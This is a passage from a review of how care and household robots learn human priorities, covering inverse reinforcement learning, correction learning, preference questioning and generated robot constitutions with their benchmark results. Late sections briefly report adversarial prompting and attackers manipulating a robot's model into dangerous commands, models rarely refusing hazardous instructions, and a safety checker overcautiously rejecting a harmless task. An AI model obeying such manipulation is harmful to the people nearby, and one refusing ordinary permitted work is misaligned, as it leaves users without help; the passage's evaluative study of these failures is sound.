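Oliveira and colleagues list several limitations. They measured behaviour, not what participants believed or intended. They studied two groups and one kind of altruism, in a simple game with a single obvious way to help. They paid participants a flat fee, so a gift reduced a player's score but not their earnings, which may have exaggerated the difference between the groups. They also suggest having Latino and White people play the money task, and say the AI is culturally misaligned if the people don't behave as the agents did. A study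 they cite gives reason to be cautious about carrying a value from one game to another. In that study, Maasai men played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

They also leave open how much data a machine would need to learn a new reward function or adapt an old one. In the university's release, the senior author, Rajesh Rao, says he expects the approach to scale with more, and more varied, data from each culture. San Diego State University's *A new way to teach AI cultural values* (2026), a release from a co-author's institution, adds that such systems should stay flexible and not categorise individuals or reinforce stereotypes. That is hard to reconcile with training one agent per ethnic group. A household robot could avoid the problem by learning from its own household, but it would then have far fewer than 2,958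 traces.

### Learning when a norm applies

The *Overcooked* agents learned how much weight to give another cook's needs, but a care robot also has to know when a need takes priority. An older line of research deals with this. *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that should respect someone's privacy when entering a bathroom but doesn't need to consider it in a kitchen.

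In their method, each norm $k$ has its own reward function $R_k$, and a neural network gives each norm a score $\alpha_k$ that depends on the robot's situation $s$ and the context $c$, such as who currently wants help. The scores add up to 1, and the robot acts on

$$R(s,c) = \sum_{k} \alpha_k(s,c)\,R_k(s),$$

or simply on the norm with the highest score. The method learns the rewards and the scores together from demonstrations, so the ranking of the norms can change from one moment to the next without anybody writing it down.

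Guo and colleagues tested this in two simulations. In one, a robot waiter crosses a 15-by-15 grid to reach the kitchen. It should go to the nearest guest who wants a drink or a snack, or keep out of everyone's way if no one does. In the other, a supply car follows a marathon runner and should drive to a supply point only if the runner stops there. Each simulation used 500 demonstrations.

With only one guest or one supply point, the new method and three standard IRL methods all learned to help every time. Two of the standard methods never learned to leave the runner alone when he didn't need anything. The new method learned this because its scores could switch between the norm for helping and the norm for staying away.

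Its main advantage was speed when there were more people. If each guest either wants something or doesn't, five guests have 32 possible combinations and ten have 1,024. A standard method that treats every combination as a separate situation takes exponentially longer as the number of guests grows. The new method needed only one reward function per guest, plus one for reaching the kitchen, so its running time grew linearly.

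The method assumes that the robot's actions don't affect the context. That is doubtful for a waiter, since a guest who has just received a drink presumably stops wanting one. It's even more doubtful in the old man's flat, where the tablet stops being urgent once the robot gives it to him. Guo and colleagues also generated their demonstrations with a computer that followed rules they had chosen, and they included each guest's status and distance in the network's inputs. The experiment shows that a machine can recover a changing order of priorities from behaviour when people have specified which facts the order depends on. It doesn't show whether human behaviour is consistent enough for this, because the simulations contained none.

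### Physical robots that learned from people

None of these experiments used a physical robot. Robots that have learned social behaviour from people have mostly learned how to move around them. For *Ratatouille*, Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025) recorded 11 hours of a person supervising a small wheeled robot on a crowded university campus, often with 5 to 30 people nearby. The robot followed a set path by itself, and the person took over when necessary. The researchers then used behavioural cloning, not IRL, to train a network to copy the robot's recorded behaviour.

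They tested it in 24 real episodes with four to six people around the robot. With plain copying, the robot succeeded in 38% of them and hit something about six times per 100 metres, often by driving straight into a person. With the improved version, it succeeded in 79% and had about one collision per 100 metres, usually a slight clip while turning. With SCAND, a copying method from 2022, it succeeded in 25%.

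The plain and improved versions learned from the same recordings, so the improved version behaved more politely because of choices engineers made about training. For example, they added a mirror image of every scene so that a robot shown someone passing on the left could also learn to pass on the right. They also limited how much of the network could represent the path, because the robot was just following it in 73% of the data, and a network can do well on such data while making little use of information about people. The researchers did not compare either version with a hand-written controller, so the test doesn't show whether learning was worth the effort.

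In *HALO*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025) learned a reward function instead of copying actions. People looked at scenes from a robot's camera and answered five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot could turn left or speed up and whether it was in danger. They labelled about 107,000 frames of existing recordings this way. Almost all of these recordings showed the robot doing well, so the researchers added about 33,000 more frames, including about 100 short clips that would have ended in a collision or other unsafe behaviour if the robot had carried on. In places that did not appear in the training data, a physical robot using the learned reward had a success rate at least a third higher than that of rival camera-based systems. Engineers can also add the learned reward to an ordinary hand-designed planner as one more penalty and keep the rest of their rules.

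*Learning from Humans for Proactive Assistance in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (Yang and Mavrogiannis, 2026) directly compares a robot that learned from people with a hand-written baseline. The robot, an arm on a wheeled base, helps a person carry a bulky object around obstacles. It learned from recordings of 31 pairs of people carrying a 27-kilogram object, and it predicts how such a pair would move the object next. One comparison controller used a hand-designed planner that aimed for smooth, quick progress along the route. Another made no plan and only gave way when the person pushed or pulled.

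Six members of the research group, none of whom had used the system before, made 18 trips each with a storage container, without knowing which controller was running. With the learned predictions, people did 20.4% less physical work on average than with the hand-designed planner, and finished 6.9% sooner. Compared with the robot that only gave way, they did 59.2% less work and finished 12.9% sooner. This was a small pilot study, but it is evidence that learning from watching people can improve on a sensible rule for how to help. It doesn't provide evidence about learning whom to help, because engineers wrote the layer, shared by all three controllers, that adjusts the robot's movement when the person pushes and so gives the person influence over where the object goes.

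Hand-written controllers are still the practical choice in some settings. Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026), in *RESONATE*, compared eight of them in 320 runs with a physical robot, and 30 participants rated the robot's behaviour. One of the two best performers adds a penalty for driving through the space in front of a person. The researchers had also planned to include controllers trained by reinforcement learning, but most of those failed too often outside simulation. A popular one could make only one decision every two seconds on the robot's own computer, while the hand-written ones made 20 a second. At its top speed of 0.6 metres per second, the robot would have travelled 1.2 metres between decisions. The trained controllers had not learned from watching people, and Han and colleagues ran theirs on a laptop, so these results are only weak evidence about imitation. They do show that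 a robot needs enough computing power to use what it has learned.

A robot that helps people also changes what they do next, as the third round of *Overcooked* showed. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, studied this effect with household assistants that learn by watching people and then act without being asked. Researchers usually test such systems against a fixed record or model of what a person does. When Patel and Chernova instead used a simulated person who adapted to the robot, the best earlier methods did far worse, and some created more work than they saved. Their own method held up much better.

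## How few observations are enough

A robot that only watches could wait a long time to see the daughter choose between responding to a thud and giving a tablet. Suppose there is one thud a week, at a random moment in a 16-hour day, and giving the daily tablet takes ten minutes. The two will coincide about once in 96 weeks. If the robot asked her which comes first, it would have an answer in seconds. A count of observations is therefore hard to interpret unless we also know who chose them and how much the robot already knew.

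### Few features and a good prior

The number of possible orders sets a lower limit on how many answers a robot needs. A robot that considers all six orders of three demands equally likely is missing about 2.6 bits of information ($\log_2 6$). One bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely, so the robot needs at least three such answers to be sure of finding the order. Ten demands have about 3.6 million possible orders and require at least 22 answers. If a designer removes seven of the ten demands beforehand, the robot will appear to learn about seven times as fast, but if one of those seven matters to the family, the robot can never find out.

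In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, a paper due at a conference next May, Mirenzi and Admoni (2027) simulated a robot that learned the weights of 10 to 30 features from comparisons between two options. They scored its beliefs from 0 (complete ignorance) to 1 (certainty about the true weights). When the robot chose its own questions, it needed about 1.6 comparisons per feature to reach 0.8, or 16 comparisons for 10 features and 48 for 30. The simulated person who answered the questions never made a mistake.

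An informative prior also reduces the number of observations the robot needs. If the robot starts out 90% sure that a household ranks injury above medicine and medicine above tidying, and gives each of the other five orders 2%, its uncertainty is only 0.7 bits, compared with 2.6 bits if it considered all six orders equally likely.

The same prior slows the robot's learning in an unusual home, so whoever sets the prior decides which families the robot will understand quickly. Suppose each choice the robot sees is 3.3 times as likely under the household's real order as under the expected one, the same strength of evidence as one act of help from the neighbour who carries shopping. The robot would need four such choices to consider the real order more likely than the expected one. If it had started with all six orders equally likely, one choice would have been enough.

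### Asking and teaching

A robot that picks its own yes-or-no questions can't gain more than one bit per question on average. If it expects the answer "yes" with probability $m$, its average gain is

$$H(m) = -m\log_2 m - (1-m)\log_2(1-m) \le 1.$$

The gain is largest at $m = 1/2$, when the question splits the remaining possibilities in half. The robot can't do better because it has to choose the question before it knows the answer.

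A person who already knows the ranking can choose more informative comparisons than a robot can. To teach a ranking of ten demands, the daughter only has to say that the first comes before the second, the second before the third, and so on. These nine comparisons determine the whole order, whereas a robot asking its own questions needs at least 22 to be sure of it.

In Mirenzi and Admoni's simulations, an ideal teacher needed about 0.8 comparisons per feature, half as many as the robot needed when it asked. But this teacher always knew exactly what the robot believed. In a real family, the daughter might not know what the neighbour taught the robot on Thursday, and teach it again on Friday. When four simulated teachers took turns without seeing one another's lessons, they needed about 1.1 comparisons per feature. The robot could reduce this number by starting each turn with a comparison that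 showed the teacher what it had learned since that teacher's last turn. When it chose the comparison to correct that particular teacher's outdated beliefs about what it knew, the number fell to about 0.95.

Mirenzi and Admoni then had 101 people teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate, a task with nine features. Each session had 16 rounds, half of them taught by a simulated co-teacher whose lessons the participants couldn't see. Participants taught the robot more successfully when it told them what they had missed, but the effect was small. The robot chose its own questions in some sessions, but Mirenzi and Admoni did not analyse those sessions in the paper, so only results from simulated teachers support the claim that teaching the robot takes half as many rounds as letting it ask questions. The participants also had a picture of the correct table, whereas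 the daughter has no such guide to how many minutes a tablet can be delayed to check on a noise.

### When the person knows that the robot is learning

Ordinary IRL assumes that the person is doing a task without trying to teach it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a robot can learn more when the person is teaching. For example, making coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor way to teach it to make coffee. A person who wanted it to learn would show it where the spare beans are and what to do if the pot has been on the hotplate too long. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a robot that simply adopted the person's reward function would want coffee for itself.

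Their alternative, cooperative IRL, is a game for two players. The human knows the values, written $\theta$, and the robot doesn't. Both know how likely each possible $\theta$ was at the outset, both see what the other does, and both receive the same reward at every step:

$$r_t = R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta).$$

Here $a^H_t$ is the human's action and $a^R_t$ is the robot's. The human's $\theta$ determines the robot's reward, so the robot has a reason to learn $\theta$ and the human has a reason to show it.

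An example in the paper shows why an inefficient action can be better. A woman and her robot make paperclips and staples. She values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. She goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so that she likes staples very slightly more. If she does what is best for her own turn, she makes two staples. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 more. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each. The totals are

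$$\text{two staples: } 2(0.51) + 90(0.51) = 46.92, \qquad \text{one of each: } 1 + 50 = 51.$$

By making one of each, the demonstrator gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. By the same calculation, this choice is better for her whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. A demonstrator who ignored the robot would make one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5.

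Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared expert and instructive demonstrations on a simulated grid where some areas were worth more than others. A program played the human and steered for the first half of the time, then the robot took over from a random position. In an expert demonstration, the program went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. In an instructive one, it visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of values, with either 3 or 10 features, the robot did better after instructive demonstrations, and the advantage was largest when it assumed the demonstrator was moderately reliable.

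To show the robot how to respond to a thud, the daughter in the old man's flat might deliberately knock a shampoo bottle off the shelf, put down the pill box and walk to the bathroom. That would save the robot 96 weeks of waiting. But a robot running ordinary IRL would see her interrupt her father's medicine to look at a bottle she had just knocked over, and might infer that she cares a lot about bottles. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers to expect such demonstrations, because people who get used to the system will start teaching it whether or not it can recognise a lesson.

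Working out the best strategy for both players takes a lot of computation. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues reduced that computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. In their solutions to larger problems, the human teaches, the robot interprets her actions as teaching, and she ends up better off. These solutions show what two ideal partners would do, but as the 2016 paper acknowledges, nobody can program the human.

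### Corrections

People can also teach a robot without planning a lesson, by stopping it when it does something wrong. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) studied 3,585 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it put shapes into colour-coded holes. The arm sometimes headed for the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one, and people could take hold of it at any time.

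The researchers wanted to know whether the timing of a person's intervention helps to reveal their goal. For each possible goal, their model estimates how likely a person with that goal would be to intervene at that moment, and it gives more weight to goals that make the timing likely. Combining the timing with where the person took hold and which way they first pushed gave a better early guess at the goal than either source did alone, but only when the analysis left out corrections from the last tenth of the movement. By the time the person let go, the timing added nothing, because people usually released the arm very close to the goal. Timing can therefore help the robot guess the goal earlier within a single correction, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of corrections the robot needs.

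In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) get more training data from each correction by turning it into many comparisons. They assume that the person's path is better than the robot's planned one at each of 30 points along the way, and that the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse in the moments before the person stepped in. They used 876 corrections, again from 120 people supervising a robot arm, and trained on about 525 of them. This gives nearly 16,000 comparisons from the corrected paths alone, though the 30 from each correction are far from independent because they come from one movement of the hand.

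Comparisons from after the intervention were best for inferring the goal, while those from before it were best for predicting when a person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds. Performance barely changed for people whose corrections were not in the training data. This is limited evidence about learning values because the experimenters had given all the participants the same job, and they wanted similar things. The researchers also supplied the true goal of each correction during training. They tested the model on recordings and did not use it to change a robot's behaviour.

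A robot can also learn more from each correction by assuming that it applies for longer. The system in Cai, Peng and Zhou's *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) shows a supervisor where a car or robot arm is about to go. If the supervisor intervenes, the system assumes that they would make the same correction at each of the next several predicted moments. Cai and colleagues report that this reduced the number of demonstrations it needed. The assumption fails if it extends too far ahead, because a car that steers left to avoid a parked car should not keep steering left after passing it.

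### A model that has already read about homes

The systems that learn fastest in recent experiments start with a model already trained on human text or images. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration, using a robot that tidies rooms. The user types in a few examples, such as yellow shirts and white socks in the drawer, and dark purple and black shirts in the closet. A language model summarises them as a rule (light clothes in the drawer, dark ones in the closet) and applies it to items not in the examples.

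The researchers wrote 96 test scenarios, each with 4 to 10 examples and 2 to 5 places to put things. The model, a version of GPT-3, put 91.2% of new objects where the scenario's imaginary user wanted them. Without examples, it placed 45.6% correctly, compared with roughly 30% for random placement. On a physical robot, the system put away 85.0% of 240 objects correctly, and most of the failures came from the camera and the gripper.

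A handful of examples raised the model's score from 46% to 91%. Those examples were well chosen, with two for every drawer, shelf or box in the scenario. The model also relied on knowledge it had already learned from human writing, such as that socks are clothes and that navy is a dark colour. When Wu and colleagues substituted WordNet, a dictionary-like database in which experts have arranged words by meaning, for that knowledge, the score from the same examples was 67.5%.

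A small set of examples can also fit more than one rule. When the researchers skipped the summary and asked the model to place new objects directly, accuracy fell to 78.5%. In their illustration, it put black socks in the drawer, which counts as a mistake because dark clothes belong in the closet. But the four examples fit just as well with a rule that puts all socks in the drawer and sorts only shirts by colour. A person might have read them that way too. A fifth example showing where a pair of dark socks goes would have settled which rule was meant, as would asking the user.

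### Up to ten questions

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system that asks users about their preferences. CLIPR first looks through 10 or 11 sample requests with their possible responses, but without the right answers. It identifies which preferences would affect the choice, asks the user up to ten questions about them, and turns the answers into a short list of rules. It then asks the user again only if its accuracy drops unusually far below its average. It accepts a change to the rules only if the new version does at least as well on the decisions made since the last change.

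They tested this on three sets of household decisions. In each decision, several responses would satisfy the request, but only one matched the user's preferences. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched those preferences, averaged over four language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

| What the model had to go on | Kitchen requests | Tidying | Fetching items |
|---|---|---|---|
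| The request only | 50.3 | 28.0 | 30.8 |
| Examples with answers, summarised as in TidyBot | 75.3 | 35.5 | 31.0 |
| Examples with answers, not summarised | 82.8 | 38.1 | 27.4 |
| Up to 15 questions, kept as a transcript | 64.0 | 33.8 | 60.3 |
| CLIPR | 83.3 | 47.8 | 67.1 |

Asking questions made the most difference for fetching. The imaginary user had a strict ranking in each of ten categories, such as Coke over Pepsi over Sprite. Knowing that someone prefers Coke to Pepsi doesn't reveal whether they prefer apples to oranges, so a few examples left most of the rankings unknown, while ten questions could cover all ten categories. In the kitchen, where a preference for cold drinks settles many requests, examples with answers did about as well as CLIPR. Tidying involved a much wider range of objects and places, and even CLIPR got more than half of the choices wrong.

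CLIPR also received more than the answers to ten questions. Somebody had to supply sample requests that brought out the relevant preferences, and the researchers chose the number of examples and questions to suit each dataset. The method assumes that the user accepts or rejects every decision afterwards and corrects the wrong ones. The fetching test had 309 decisions. The researchers took this feedback from the answer key, and another language model played the user in the conversations.

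Hyk and Saisubramanian also ran a study with 30 people aged 18 to 30. CLIPR asked each person up to five open questions about kitchen preferences, then made choices in 14 similar situations and 41 less familiar ones. The less familiar situations involved new objects, dietary needs or social settings, and some were set outside the kitchen but depended on the same kind of preference. CLIPR chose correctly in 84.0% of the similar situations and 87.3% of the less familiar ones. A comparison method that asked questions but kept only the transcript scored 69.5% and 85.3%, so CLIPR clearly outperformed it only in the similar situations.

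Five questions were enough for seven kinds of preference because users answered in ordinary language, and the one-bit limit applies only to yes-or-no answers. When asked what sort of cold drink they liked, one user said plain or lightly sweet, and no caffeine after 2 pm. That one reply covers sweetness, caffeine and the time of day. CLIPR turned it into a rule to avoid caffeine "after lunch", which is precise enough for coffee but would not be for a blood-pressure tablet.

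The study held the preference profile fixed to compare the methods fairly. It therefore shows that CLIPR can recover a given set of preferences from a short conversation. Real users may have preferences that are less consistent than a profile or that they can't put into words.

### Common norms and one household's priorities

Pretraining gives a robot a prior without anyone writing down a list of probabilities. A pretrained model may already have learned, for example, that people generally check on a possible fall before they pick up newspapers. *EgoNormia* (2025) is a benchmark that tests this kind of general knowledge through judgements about physical social norms in first-person video. A high score would show that a model can identify what most people consider appropriate in a scene, but not that it has learned what the people in one particular flat want.

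The first row of the CLIPR table measures that gap: recent language models, given only the request, matched the user's preference in 28% to 50% of cases. More general knowledge would probably not help much, because the researchers had invented the profiles and any permitted response could have been the preferred one. A model needs information about the user in such cases, and the rise from 31% to 67% in the fetching test shows that it can use that information well.

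General knowledge can also slow learning. The old man may hate anyone checking on him in the bathroom, but a model trained on thousands of accounts of falls among the elderly could need many observations to learn that preference. The designers of a household robot might want it to learn slowly about falls but quickly about where the socks go. A pretrained model has no setting that separates the two, so engineers have to add one, for example by letting users' answers change the rules about tidying but not the rules about emergencies.

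These quick results mostly concern drinks, snacks, storage places and the position of a cup. If the old man and his daughter disagreed about whether the robot should come into the bathroom after a thud, two questions would be enough to learn both preferences, but not to decide whose should take priority.

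## Written rules derived from human data

Engineers can show people a range of conflicts like the one between the old man's wishes and his daughter's, record their verdicts and have a program find a rule that fits them. The priorities then come from those people's judgements rather than the engineers' own, but the robot stores the rule as text that people can read and change.

### Rules from ethicists' verdicts

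In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe a program that turns ethicists' verdicts into a principle for a particular domain. They used it in eldercare, among other domains, to develop a principle for a Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot's options included charging its battery, so the principle also had to determine when it could do so.

The program scores each action on features such as harm, benefit and respect for a person's autonomy. For example, saying nothing when a patient refuses medication might count as one degree of harm. Ethicists then judge which of two actions is right in a series of cases. The program uses inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules consistent with examples, to find a principle that reproduces all their verdicts and is no more specific than necessary.

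Suppose the old man refuses a tablet, and the robot can either accept his refusal or tell his daughter. The ethicists want it to tell her if missing the tablet would do him two degrees of harm, and to accept his refusal if missing it would do no harm. The program could then produce a rule that the robot should tell her whenever that prevents at least one degree of harm. If an ethicist objects that one degree isn't enough to override his wishes, the program adds that case and raises the minimum to two, so the ethicist corrects the rule without having to write it.

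Anderson and Anderson checked their principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Ethicists agreed with the system's judgement on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. This is a good result for described cases, but the method depends on cases where ethicists agree. Ethicists might all want the robot to enter the bathroom if the chance of a fall is 90% and to stay out if it is 1%. Limits of 2% and 80% both fit those verdicts. To narrow the range, ethicists would have to judge the cases in between, where they are least likely to agree.

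### A written objective as evidence

A robot can also learn from a reward function that somebody wrote by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the robot should treat this function as evidence of what the designer wanted, and should take into account where she expected the robot to work. In the paper's example, an engineer expects her robot to cross lawns and dirt paths, so she rewards it for reaching its target quickly and keeping off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so a robot that takes her reward function literally may drive into it.

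A household robot could also meet something its designer didn't expect. Suppose she tested it in a flat with clear floors, and the old man then comes home from hospital with an oxygen tube that trails across the living room. Her reward function neither rewards nor penalizes rolling over tubes.

Inverse reward design assumes that a designer usually writes weights that lead to good behaviour in the place she has in mind:

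$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\big)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the set of weights she wrote, $w^*$ is the set she meant, and $\tilde\phi$ gives the average feature totals that a robot following $\tilde w$ would produce in the test flat. The parameter β now measures how good she is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule turns this formula into a probability for every possible $w^*$. Since the test flat had no tubes, the total for "tubes rolled over" is zero whatever she wrote, and its weight doesn't affect the formula. The robot therefore learns nothing from her leaving tubes out, and stays as unsure about them as it was under its prior.

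Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot off the tube, however. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to scoring −50, 0 and +50 points for rolling over the tube, and a detour loses 2 points. Rolling over the tube scores 0 on average, so a robot that maximised its average reward would roll over it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning. A robot that compared the worst cases, −50 and −2, would take the detour.

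The exact calculation is very slow, but the robot can approximate it with ordinary IRL. It works out what the written reward function would make it do in the test flat, treats that behaviour as β demonstrations, and infers a reward from them. It uses a larger β when it assumes the designer is more reliable.

In simulated grid worlds, the cautious robot avoided lava even when the designer had given it no feature for lava. When two sensors that had always agreed during testing gave conflicting readings, it chose a target that both recognised, whereas a literal robot went to squares that only one sensor identified as the target.

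The same caution could be harmful in the flat. If nobody lay on the floor during testing, the robot has no evidence about whether to approach someone who does, and planning for the worst case might keep it away. It would often do better to ask. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) have the robot ask the designer to compare reward functions, and it chooses the comparisons that should reveal most about what she wants. They report that this substantially outperformed the original method in new environments. An engineer could answer such questions, but the old man would probably find it hard to choose between two sets of weights.

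### Constitutions from photographs and injury reports

In 2009, roboticists could still object that nobody knew how to program Asimov's laws because they are in English. A robot controlled by a language model can take its rules in English, as a "robot constitution" placed at the start of each request. In March 2025, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, which presents a way to generate such constitutions from data and a test called the ASIMOV Benchmark. They wanted to cover the many ordinary hazards, such as a soft toy on a hot stove, that nobody could list in full.

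The researchers started with frames from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks. These scenes were harmless, so an AI model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, suggested a change that would make each one risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot or a chainsaw to the table, and an image generator made the change. Gemini then wrote several possible contexts for the picture, desirable and undesirable instructions for each context, and rules that would prevent the undesirable ones. The context matters because a demolition robot may have a good reason to pick up a chainsaw, but a robot butler clearing the table doesn't. One of the resulting rules was never to point a running chainsaw at any living being.

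More test situations came from injury reports by about 100 US hospitals with emergency departments. The team took 338,265 cases from 2023 and used Gemini to generate scenes from the viewpoint of the injured person or somebody nearby. In one scene, a 68-year-old woman is about to stand on a chair to reach the top shelf of her closet, and the undesirable instruction is to stand on the very edge of the chair. To make some questions harder, a model added details meant to reverse the right answer. The benchmark also includes dilemmas, some from science fiction.

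A random selection of rules would contain a lot of repetition, so the most successful method had a model go through the long list and add a rule only if it didn't overlap with one already chosen or create an ethical conflict. The model could then amend the rules by repeatedly generating a situation in which following a rule would turn out badly and rewriting the rule to deal with it. For example, a robot that must never injure a human being might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the model changed Asimov's First Law to allow for minimising harm.

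Sermanet and colleagues want people to review generated constitutions before using them, and some of the rules show why. One tells the robot not to touch door handles without adult supervision, which could keep it out of the bathroom after a thud. Another, in a constitution of 64 rules, requires the robot to get consent before any action. This rule has the same flaw as ALMI's original fall rule, since an unconscious person can't consent. The same constitution also has a rule to always put human safety first, so the model has to work out which of the two rules applies. An engineer who notices either mistake can find and delete the rule.

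### What the 84.3% measures

People supplied the correct answers by voting on whether instructions were undesirable, which produced 1,140 labels. The "alignment rate" is the percentage of instructions on which the model's answer matched the human one. A model with a constitution judges whether the instruction violates it, while a model without one judges whether the instruction is undesirable, which Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge is a more ambiguous question.

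They tested each constitution in a normal mode and an "adversary" mode, in which the model was prompted to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution if it had one. The headline figure averages the two modes. All results below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Rules given to the model | Normal (%) | Adversary (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 33.6 | 58.6 |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1 | 65.1 | 75.1 |
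| Nine rules written by the AI company Anthropic | 86.4 | 69.8 | 78.1 |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1 | 58.4 | 68.7 |
| The same 32 rules after five rounds of amendment | 86.7 | 74.6 | 80.6 |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment | 87.7 | 80.9 | 84.3 |

The best constitution beats no constitution by about 26 points on average, but about 24 of those points come from adversary mode, where a model without a constitution is bound to score badly if it obeys the adversarial prompt. The adversary-mode result is useful evidence about a robot that somebody has tampered with. For a robot in normal use, the gain is about 4 points, and part of that may come from the easier question.

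Before amendment, the 32 generated rules did worse in normal mode than no rules. Amendment raised their average from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds of it lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. In normal mode, the three words "Do no harm" scored 86.3%, nearly as much as the 128 amended rules. Most of the relevant knowledge must therefore have been in the model already.

The 84.3% probably also overstates the winning constitution's performance slightly, because the researchers used the same questions to pick it from 339 constitutions and to score it. Gemini wrote most of the situations as well as the rules, so a hazard it missed could be absent from both. The hospital reports provide some protection against this, because the winning rules came from photographs but were also tested on questions based on those reports.

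A constitution can also become too long to read. The winning constitution has about 300,000 characters, or roughly 50,000 words, and few families would check that much text before letting a robot hand out tablets. A version with 32 rules generated from science fiction scored 82.3% with about 2,000 words, which seems a much better trade-off between score and length.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) describes where those rules came from. A model recalled decisions by robots and AIs in 824 works, mostly films, television and novels, and wrote alternatives to each decision. Three people labelled 264 possible answers to 51 questions drawn from six of the works. The headline alignment rate of 95.8% covers only the 189 answers on which all three agreed, which were probably the easier ones. The fictional machines' decisions matched human judgement 21.2% of the time, perhaps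 partly because stories usually need something to go wrong.

Asimov's Three Laws scored 95.8% after one automatic amendment. The original laws scored 91.0%, a difference of about nine answers. In adversary mode, the same amendment lowered the score from 70.9% to 45.0%. The best constitution generated from science fiction scored 91.5% in normal mode and 92.3% in adversary mode. Without a constitution, the model scored 79.4% in normal mode and 23.3% in adversary mode, again on the vaguer question.

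### From judging a scene to acting in it

A model can judge an instruction correctly and still break a rule when it has to apply that rule itself. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested this using physical rules in ASIMOV-2.0, the next version of the benchmark. For example, they told models that a robot could lift 10 kilograms with one arm, 20 with two and nothing heavier, then showed them a picture and asked them to point to the objects the robot could lift. In September 2025, the models broke the rules between 38.6% and 75% of the time.

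These errors don't all come from ignoring the rule. A model may interpret "nothing over 20 kilograms" correctly but misjudge a box, because it has to estimate the weight from the box's appearance. Rewording the rule wouldn't improve that estimate. When Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on 200 examples that went through each object in turn, it broke the rules less often than any other model they compared.

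ASIMOV-2.0 also shows how much scores depend on the form of the question. On written scenes, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. When asked how a proposed action would affect the risk, the top models scored 74%. Jindal and colleagues also report an accuracy gap between text and video of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1, 40% for GPT-5 and less for Gemini. These figures describe the models of September 2025, and later models may do better, but they are a reason not to treat a score on written scenes as a prediction of how a robot with a camera will behave.

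Recognising a hazard doesn't guarantee a safe plan either. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews several tests in simulated homes. One of them, AGENTSAFE (2025), groups 8,100 hazardous instructions by Asimov's laws. Even models that perceived the scene well refused almost none of these instructions. In SafeAgentBench (2024), models refused only 5% to 10% of hazardous instructions. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, argue that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no judgements can't adequately show whether a model makes safe decisions. Their benchmark has 1,632 tasks, 540 of which test safety over a longer stretch of activity.

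One remedy is to have a second model check each command against the constitution before the robot carries it out, much as Arkin's ethical governor checks the use of force. Sermanet and colleagues tried this on seven driving commands from an earlier study in which attackers had manipulated a robot's model into giving dangerous instructions, such as driving into a pedestrian. The checker caught all seven with some constitutions, and also with no constitution when the prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and a reminder that the situation was real. Every command in the test was dangerous, so a checker that blocked everything would also have scored 100%.

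The team's checker can be overcautious. In a live demonstration over video, it correctly allowed a person to cut a banana and objected when a hand was on the board instead. On another occasion it rejected cutting a banana, citing a rule about fragile items. The rule was sensible and easy to read, but the model still had to determine what counted as fragile.

### Preferences that a user can edit

*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses written preferences to guide a robot's movement. Like CLIPR, the system turns what users want into a list of rules, but it also records where each rule applies. A user might write that the robot should keep its distance from people in the kitchen. A language model turns this into a rule and stores it with the relevant room, lighting, objects and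 presence of people, along with an explanation that the user can read. Later comments can add, change or delete rules. Users' rules may not override the requirements to reach the destination and avoid collisions.

As the robot moves, one model describes what its camera sees, and another picks the rules that apply and turns them into four numbers between 0 and 1:

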